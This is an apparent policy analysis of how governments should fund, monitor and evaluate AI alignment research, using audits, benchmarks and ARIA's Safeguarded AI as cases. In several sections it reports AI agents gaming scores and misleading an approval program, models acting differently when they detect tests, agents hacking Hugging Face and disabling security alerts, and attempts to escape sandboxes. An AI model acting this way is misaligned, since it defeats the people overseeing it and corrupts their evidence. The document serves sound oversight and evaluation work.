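The matrix below gives a rough assessment of alignment audits. A row for everyday harm to outsiders replaces the environmental row, because markets tend to ignore both kinds of cost.

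| | Realised | Option | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Staff time that automated audits save | Audits as a selling point, if customers start to ask for them | Free auditing software and test models |
| Everyday harm to outsiders | Faults that developers fixed because an audit found them | The same at developers that do not yet audit | Which faults ordinary questioning reveals, such as flattery |
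| Rare, severe harm | A lower chance that Anthropic releases an openly sabotaging model | The same at other developers, if regulators require audits | How to search for models that hide their aims |

Protection against rare, severe harm is probably the best reason for public funding, so governments need to estimate how much protection the research actually provides. Suppose one new model in 1,000 would openly sabotage its developer, staff would notice half of these without an audit, and an audit catches 90% of the rest. The audit then has a 1 in 2,200 chance of stopping sabotage that staff would have missed. If it catches only 37%, the chance is 1 in 5,400. Blind exercises help to measure the catch rate but not how common such models are. If only one model in 100,000 would actually sabotage its developer, the benefit is a hundred times smaller, whatever the catch rate.

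A government could claim only the part of this benefit that its own money added. The National Research Council found no reliable way to work out the department's share in most of its case studies. The council's five-year assumption would also be far too generous for AI. Anthropic took less than a year to go from the first blind exercise to routine audits, so a grant that sped up such work would probably have saved only months.

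### Tests on planted flaws

Blind exercises with people are difficult to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that an auditor who has learned the answer cannot do the same exercise again, and that there are too few expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator, which can start each run without knowing the answer.

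The researchers planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each copy of an open model. They trained each copy either on examples of the behaviour or on documents describing it, then trained it not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

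The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which uses a second model to write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. By the National Research Council's rule, the tool's benefit is the difference, 22.5 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On models trained on examples with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools made the investigator worse. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. A grant-holder could therefore make the same tool look successful or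 unsuccessful by choosing different test models. The funder should choose the models, or at least require several kinds.

Even the hardest of these models may be easier to audit than a model with a natural flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model and leaves traces that researchers can find, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Tests with planted flaws also cover only problems that somebody has already imagined.

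### The automated-researchers study

Most alignment benchmarks also test for known problems, and AI agents can now improve the scores quickly and cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers on ten failures: flattering agreement, obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, inventing facts, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a badly specified goal and concealing uncertainty.

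Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. They could see one another's results. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. A method's overall score was zero unless it improved every benchmark. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability did not count.

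Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

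For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. On deception, Anthropic also compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

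The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for the full 48 hours, excluding the computing for training and testing, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. A funder should therefore be less impressed than before by a project whose main result is a higher score on a public benchmark.

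In a further test, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. This figure overstates the achievement, because normal training has to deal with more than ten failures and the agent was optimising for the same audit that was used to score it.

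None of this shows that agents can deal with failures nobody has measured. The researchers chose these ten partly because public benchmarks existed. Some failures may appear only once in millions of conversations, or only when an agent works for days. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

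*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse problem for research without a clear score: even honest AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then release an unsafe model with false confidence, which is more dangerous than knowing the research had failed.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. This happened with the automated researchers, where a monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent reran an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

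These are only the cases that the monitor caught. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody knows how much cheating it missed. Planting known cheating among the attempts would give an estimate.

A similar problem arose in an earlier experiment, where AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in an alignment task but also found ways to game the score, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

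Several measures are harder to game than one. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A funder can guard against the same problem in grant-holders by paying an outside team to build a test that they never see. For a £450,000 grant, spending £20,000 on this would be reasonable. The test works properly only once, because other researchers will start to aim at it after the results are out.

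### Models that recognise tests

A secret test may still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how well 12 models can tell test records from real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank them correctly between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

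Realistic tests can keep models from recognising that they are being tested, at least for a while. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models did little better than chance at telling the AI Security Institute's simulated coding work from real use. Those models are now old, and OpenAI has since warned that a test that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

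A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. Their guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

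*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment on a newer model, found the more worrying pattern. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one kind of task.

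The same figures could mislead a funder. Suppose a grant-holder's training method cuts cheating in tests from 34% to 7%. A method that merely taught the model to suspect when it was being tested could produce the same result, and the model would still cheat in 34% of real tasks. An evaluator should therefore check whether the method makes the model more likely to notice tests. Chen and colleagues did this with larger models and rejected methods that increased test awareness. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also suppress the signals linked to this awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

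Comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI did, is even safer. Few academics have such records, so a government that negotiates access to models for its grant-holders should also ask for anonymised records.

### Replication, adoption and reputation

Funders can judge research partly by whether other teams get the same result when they repeat the experiment, which makes the original less likely to be a mistake or a fluke. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is a published replication of the 2025 auditing exercise, and it lets outsiders study a similar model with a hidden aim. Some of the same people worked on both, so it is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be. Replication on the same type of model also can't show that a method will work on the next type.

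Adoption by a developer is better evidence of usefulness, because it takes money and effort. But a company may use a method because it is cheap or looks good in a report, and may quietly drop it when it slows down a release. A funder should ask which models the method was used on and whether its results have ever delayed or changed a release. If the developer has never acted on a result, it may be using the method only for appearances.

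A method may also appear in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This shows that somebody relies on the method, but not that the reliance is justified. Anthropic, for example, cited its audits as evidence before Treutlein and colleagues had tested them on saboteurs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, lists research on alignment safety cases and finds that none of it had been formally peer reviewed.

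A method's use in an official standard is a stronger sign that it will have an effect. The National Research Council found that standards were extremely important in getting new technology into buildings and vehicles, and that efficiency research often provided the basis for those standards. But a standard can also keep an outdated method in use, and that risk is greater in AI than in refrigerators.

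Citations are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Researchers cite methods they criticise, and developers can use a method without citing it. Automated research will make citation counts even less useful. Each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study came with a short paper that had to cite at least five others. If agents published such papers, this study alone would add at least 8,000 citations, many to work that was already well known. In the study, 98% of the proposals on flattering agreement used variations of one published technique.

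Experts can weigh all this evidence in a review several years later. The National Research Council recommends regular reviews that include specialists who don't receive the programme's money. It had found that the department's own evaluations were inconsistent and often overstated economic benefits. But reviewers who know how events turned out will tend to judge a funding decision by its outcome, even when the outcome was due to luck. They should first assess the decision using only what the funder knew at the time, then assess the results separately. The Council considers a programme without any failed projects too cautious, so failures alone should not count against a funder.

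### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

Real incidents avoid some of the weaknesses of artificial tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

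Better isolation would have stopped the attack regardless of the agents' goals, and a monitor that detected messages between them might have exposed it early. The incident therefore strengthens the case for research on containment and on groups of agents, an area that the IAPS respondents had already rated highly. Research on why models pursue scores single-mindedly might address the cause, but we cannot tell from the incident whether any particular theory would have worked.

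Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. The simplest remedy is to deny agents permission to change alerts, which is ordinary computer security and needs no alignment research. Research on how models interpret instructions would help more when nobody has anticipated which permissions to restrict.

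For each incident, an evaluator can ask whether an existing method would have prevented it and, if so, why the developer didn't use it. If the reason was cost or neglect, more research of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Developers can also test a new method on the records of an old incident. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Such a test is fair only if the researchers finished the method before they knew about the incident, because it is easy to build a monitor that catches a known attack. Models may also pass a test because their training included something similar. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had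 built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Serious incidents are rare, but near misses are more common. OpenAI's automated auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. Suppose a developer records 400 attempts by agents to leave a test environment in a year. A barrier stops 380, staff catch 18 of the other 20, and two succeed. A new monitor that catches half of the attempts that pass the barrier would reduce the expected escapes from two to one, which is too small a change to detect from one year's count. Testing the monitor on records of all 20 attempts gives a better estimate of how well it works. If it catches ten, its true rate is probably between 27% and 73%. This assumes the monitor is as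 good at spotting the attempts staff missed as the ones they caught, which may be optimistic.

A funder that relies only on records of incidents and near misses will still favour research on visible failures. A model that successfully hides its aims leaves no incident to study, so the funder will neglect the kind of deception that is hardest to find.

### Reactors, vaccines and asteroids

US nuclear regulators also use near misses, reviewing events at reactors and estimating how close each came to damaging the core. Engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate a reactor's yearly chance of core damage, and the regulators use one in 10,000 as a benchmark. They can then justify spending on safety research by how much it lowers that chance, without waiting for a meltdown.

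Alignment researchers have no failure rates comparable to those for reactor parts. Reactor parts change slowly, so decades of records remain useful, but a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor did not. An AI model may also find ways around its safety system, which a pump cannot do. Regulators can order reactor operators to install an improvement, while most alignment methods are still voluntary.

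Governments that stockpile smallpox vaccine are buying something close to an option benefit, since the disease no longer circulates and they hope never to use the doses. They can justify the purchase because they know how deadly smallpox was, have good evidence that vaccination works and know what each dose costs. They cannot justify alignment research in the same way, because a known virus causes smallpox, while an alignment method may have to work on a model that did not exist when researchers tested it.

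Preparation for pandemic flu is a closer comparison, because nobody knows which strain will come. Governments therefore pay for the ability to develop and make a vaccine quickly, as well as for stocks of medicine. An alignment funder could pay a team a small sum each year to retest its method on new models and repair it when it stops working. Without this, a method that counted as an option in 2026 may be useless by 2028, even though the published paper has not changed.

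Asteroid defence shows how research can be valuable even when the danger never arises. Astronomers who find a large asteroid can calculate its path and often rule out a collision for the next century, so governments know that they do not need to prepare for it. Defences can also be tested on harmless asteroids. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

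A search for deceptive models could offer reassurance similar to that of an asteroid survey, but for a much shorter time. An asteroid's orbit remains predictable for decades, whereas every new training run produces a model that auditors have to examine from the beginning. A funder should therefore count the benefit of a clean audit only for as long as people use the audited model. Unlike an asteroid, a deceptive model may also behave differently when it is being watched.

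## Monitoring, stopping and auditing programmes

Once a fund has chosen its projects, officials have to decide when to pay, when to stop and how to find out later what the money achieved.

### The Alignment Project's terms after award

The Alignment Project pays grant-holders monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. The UK AI Security Institute allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Grant-holders typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor, and those with larger or longer grants report more. When the grant ends, they submit a final report, and the Alignment Project's own team decides whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes.

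These terms protect public money with little effort, since funders can learn of trouble from a monthly call long before they would from a final report. They suit work with predictable steps, such as building a set of test models. They are harder on small organisations. A team with a one-year grant of £480,000 has to find £40,000 for the first month's salaries and computing, which is easy for a university but may be impossible for a new non-profit.

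Exploratory research fits the terms less well, because a useful negative result can look like a missed milestone. Suppose a team with that £480,000 grant proves after four months that its method cannot work. Under the UK AI Security Institute's rules, a team that cannot complete its project faces a formal review. The funders may then end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has "valid reasons", which the rules do not define. The team could avoid the review by spending the remaining £320,000 on a weaker version of the method that meets the milestones. If the Institute accepted the negative result as a completed outcome and paid for three more months to write it up, it would save £200,000.

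Evidence from medical research supports some tolerance of failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that gives long grants and forgives early failures, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter government grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more papers that were highly cited, but also more flops. The two groups may have differed in ways the study could not measure.

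A funder can keep its milestones and still leave room for failure by wording them as questions. For example, it could replace "Build a detector that finds 80% of planted deceptions" with "Find out whether deception leaves a readable trace in models of this size". A team can then meet the milestone with a positive or a negative answer, and the funder can check the evidence for either.

The published terms give outsiders no role in these checks. Sponsors may favour projects they helped to develop, just as they may during selection, so at least one outsider should read each final report.

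### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA is one of the few government funders to have explained publicly why it cancelled part of an AI safety programme, the £59m Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which would let people use a powerful AI only for tasks where its output came with a mathematical guarantee. For an electricity grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the risk of blackouts. The AI would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the risk stayed within the limit. A simple program would check the proof, but the guarantee would still depend on how accurately the model described the grid.

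| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m in the first year, for 10 to 16 awards | Some projects active, others closed |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2m for three to six teams | Wider scope and more money |
| Social questions, such as who sets acceptable risks | Separate grants | Still part of the programme |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled |
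| Applications | Nine teams at first, with two to four going on to a second phase | Second phase dropped; £22m for eight cybersecurity projects |

Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gives the planned figures for theory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports the nine teams, and an ARIA procurement notice describes the second phase.

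According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), ARIA adjusted the plan early, moving the first call for applications from last place to second after commenters worried about whether anyone could apply the results. The February 2025 call for software teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), included a stage gate after 12 months, when ARIA would assess whether each team had worked out what its users needed and close any project with no viable way forward.

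ARIA stopped its £18m machine learning award before it reached a gate. It had invited applications in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. The call for applications, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages and evidence of at least £3.6m from other funders. Close to the deadline, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed to this during a call. Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that they could stop so late.

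In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, which would have covered physical systems such as energy networks. It let the existing projects run to their planned end. ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, moved the £18m to software tools in her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She also attributed the change to countries having become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

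The programme now focuses on using AI to prove that software does what it should, starting with security-critical software. This could make society more resilient to AI-assisted attacks, but most of the work is not alignment research. Officials who still count the full £59m as funding for safer AI designs will underestimate how neglected that area is.

### What the changes show about stopping

ARIA's decision to cancel was quick and cost it little. Under a UK Government policy paper on ARIA's design, programme managers can move money and change objectives and milestones, and technical experts, not ministers, choose the projects. ARIA had not yet signed a contract for the £18m, so it lost only what it had paid a few teams to develop full proposals. The other applicants lost the time they had spent on their proposals. ARIA now warns applicants to its cybersecurity call that it may make no awards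 in a given review cycle (*Safeguarded AI*, its archive of calls).

The gate for software teams would not have prompted this decision, because it tested how well the teams were working, and the change had happened outside the programme. ARIA already had a suitable indicator, since it had asked applicants for the £18m to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do and to forecast their own progress, allowing for general improvements in AI. It could have promised in advance to cancel the award if ordinary models were on course to reach the same level. Dalrymple mentions no such threshold, and without one the decision depended on a candid conversation.

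Cancelling one part also disrupted others. The machine learning team was supposed to approve the software teams' plans in May 2026, just before their gate, and to maintain the software from 2027. ARIA had to find someone else to judge the plans, and Ammann lists the maintenance of the tools after the programme as an open question. The gate was due around June 2026, and ARIA does not appear to have published the results. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven theory projects as closed and 11 as active, but does not show whether the closed ones finished or failed.

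The new cybersecurity projects are checked much more often. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £20m call for proposals, sets an eight-week cycle. Each team spends six weeks building software and proving it secure, then an independent team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. A project that starts in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles before the programme ends. The cycles can be this short because attackers can try to break a piece of software within days.

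### Writing a stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule needs an indicator, a threshold, a date and a named decision-maker. Here is one for a hypothetical three-year, £6m programme to build a detector of deceptive models:

- The indicator is how many more planted deceptions the detector finds than the best freely available tool, at the same rate of false alarms. An outside team plants the deceptions in models that the researchers have never seen.
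- The threshold is a lead of ten percentage points.
- The date is 30 September 2027, a year after the start, when the programme will have spent £1.5m.
- Three specialists who had no part in choosing the programme decide. The remaining £4.5m stays with the ministry unless at least two of them vote within a month to release it.

Comparing the programme's results with a free tool guards against the problem ARIA faced. Finding 80% of planted deceptions might be impressive in 2026 and routine a year later, so a fixed target could keep a pointless programme running.

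The test also has to be large enough. Suppose each tool finds about half of the deceptions, and the outside team tests each on 200 separate cases. A detector with a true lead of 15 points would pass 84% of the time, and one with no lead would pass about 2% of the time. With only 50 cases each, those figures would be 69% and 16%, so the ministry would too often stop good work or continue bad work.

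Under this rule, funding stops after a missed threshold unless the specialists decide to continue the programme. If it continued by default, anyone who wanted to end it would have to disappoint colleagues and put researchers out of work, and most officials would rather wait another year. The specialists should be free to continue because nobody can foresee everything a year ahead. But they should be allowed to do so only once, and should have to publish their reasons, or every missed threshold will be treated as an exception.

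The ministry should also decide beforehand what happens to the unspent money. ARIA kept its £18m within the same programme, under people who already believed in it. That may have been the best use of the money, but no rival proposal could compete for it. In the hypothetical programme, the ministry could set aside three months' salaries for an orderly close and return the rest to its general alignment budget. Researchers who know they will have time to publish and look for other work have less reason to hide bad news.

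For theoretical research, the indicator could be whether the team has settled a question that was open when the grant began, with a clear "no" counting as much as a "yes".

### Evaluating a finished programme

British officials follow the Magenta Book, HM Treasury's evaluation guidance, which accompanies the Green Book. It distinguishes between how a programme ran, what difference it made and whether that difference was worth the cost. It also advises officials to plan the evaluation before the programme starts, while they can still collect the data they will need for comparison.

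The Alignment Project could answer the first question from its own files. The second is harder because an evaluator has to know what would have happened without the grants. Where no good comparison group exists, the Magenta Book suggests methods, such as contribution analysis, that test a programme's theory of change.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, checks each step in the theory of change against the evidence and against rival explanations. Suppose a developer starts using a detector that a grant paid for. The evaluator would ask whether the developer knew of the research before choosing the detector, whether using it changed any decision about a model, and whether the developer's own staff were already building something similar.

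Evidence that a grant influenced a developer varies widely in strength. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that it did. If 90% of developers would call the research useful when it had influenced them, and 70% would say so out of politeness when it had not, a compliment raises the probability only to 56%. An internal memo that was written before the decision and relies on the team's results is much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding such a memo is 60% when the grant influenced the developer and 10% when it did not, finding one raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

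These judgements show whether the grant made a difference, but not how large the difference was. An evaluator paid by the funder may also stop looking for rival explanations too early.

### What 60 grants can reveal

An evaluator can measure the size of the effect of funding by comparing funded teams with narrowly rejected ones. The Alignment Project funded 60 teams and rejected 41 that it had shortlisted. Success might mean that another group reproduces a team's method. The table shows how high the funded teams' success rate would have to be for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 40% of unfunded teams succeed.

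| Comparison | Success rate needed among funded teams |
|---|---|
| The 20 funded and 20 rejected teams closest to the cut-off | 82% |
| All 60 funded and all 41 rejected teams | 68% |
| 60 winners and 60 losers of a lottery | 65% |
| Five rounds together, with 300 funded and 205 rejected teams | 53% |

One round can therefore detect only a very large effect. Without a lottery, the fairest comparison is between teams close to the cut-off, but it is also the least sensitive. Comparing all 101 teams can detect smaller effects, but it is less fair because the panel presumably had good reason to reject some of the 41 teams it turned down.

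Real effects may be much smaller. The medical research grants that Jacob and Lefgren studied raised publications by 7%. If the standard deviation of publications across teams is about equal to the mean, which is common, detecting a 7% rise would take roughly 3,200 teams in each group.

Rare outcomes are also hard to interpret. If developers adopted methods from six of the 60 funded teams and one of the 41 rejected teams, the fund could not safely claim success, because a split at least that favourable would occur 14% of the time even if funding made no difference.

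Funders in several countries could pool their results if they agreed to record the same outcomes. They would also need rejected teams to answer surveys years later, so they should ask for consent on the application form and pay a small fee for each reply.

Funders can use randomised trials to test their own procedures as well as the effects of their grants. The Alignment Project, with 800 applications, could hide applicants' names from reviewers on a random half of them. If a group it was worried about made up most of the applicants, the trial would probably detect a rise in that group's shortlisting rate from 13% to about 20%. A trial of monthly against quarterly reporting would have only 30 grants on each schedule, too few to detect any but a very large effect on the research, but it could still show how many hours each kind of reporting takes.

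The result of an evaluation can depend on when it is done. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) reports a British trial that used a lottery to give small firms £4,000 vouchers for services such as design. Six months after their projects ended, the winners had innovated more and increased their sales faster than the losers. After a year there was no significant difference. An alignment funder should set at least two evaluation dates in advance, perhaps two and five years after the grants end, so that nobody can choose the date that gives the more flattering result.

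### Outside scrutiny

No national audit office or parliamentary committee appears to have published a full evaluation of an AI safety institute or an alignment fund. The European Court of Auditors came closest with *EU Artificial Intelligence Ambition* (2024), which criticised the European Commission for weak monitoring of its AI investments. That audit covered AI in general and did not assess safety research.

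In Britain the National Audit Office audits the accounts of ARIA and the department that contains the AI Security Institute. It can also examine value for money, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then question officials about the audit office's findings. By law the auditors may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives, so they could not rule on whether ministers are right to worry about AI. They could still check whether the Institute followed its own selection rules, recorded its reasons and stopped failing projects.

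An auditor would find ARIA harder to judge. ARIA's *Reporting and policies* promises quarterly figures on spending and funded projects, but these don't show what the projects achieved. The agency is exempt from freedom of information law, so the public cannot demand its records. ARIA also says it is built for impact over a decade, and Ammann expects the most important uses of Safeguarded AI's tools to come from other people after the programme ends. On that view, disappointing results in 2028 would not show that the programme had failed. ARIA could make Ammann's expectation testable by publishing a target now, such as the number of outside organisations that will use the tools by the end of 2029.

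Auditors also need to know what a funder turned down and why. ARIA (2024) requires its programme directors to justify their selections internally, but nobody outside the agency can check their reasons. A fund could publish a short account, without names, two years after each round. For example, it could say, "We rejected four proposals for automated testing because we expected companies to do this work by 2028." This would reveal nothing confidential, and readers could check in 2028 whether the prediction was right. Dalrymple's explanation for cancelling the £18m award can already be checked in this way. His forecast was good if ordinary AI models can do what the cancelled team would have built by the end of 2027.

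A fund can also score reviewers' private forecasts if it has kept them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. If 30% of funded projects succeed, someone who forecasts 30% for every project will average 0.21, so a reviewer who averages 0.17 seems to know something about the individual projects.

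But luck could easily explain such a small gap. If the difference between the two people's scores typically varies by about 0.2 from one project to the next, it takes around 100 forecasts to be fairly confident that the reviewer is better. Few reviewers will ever assess that many funded projects. A fund can learn sooner by checking all its reviewers' forecasts together. If reviewers gave each method an average 30% chance of adoption, and developers adopted six out of 60, the reviewers were about three times too optimistic. The fund should then lower the adoption estimates in its next round.
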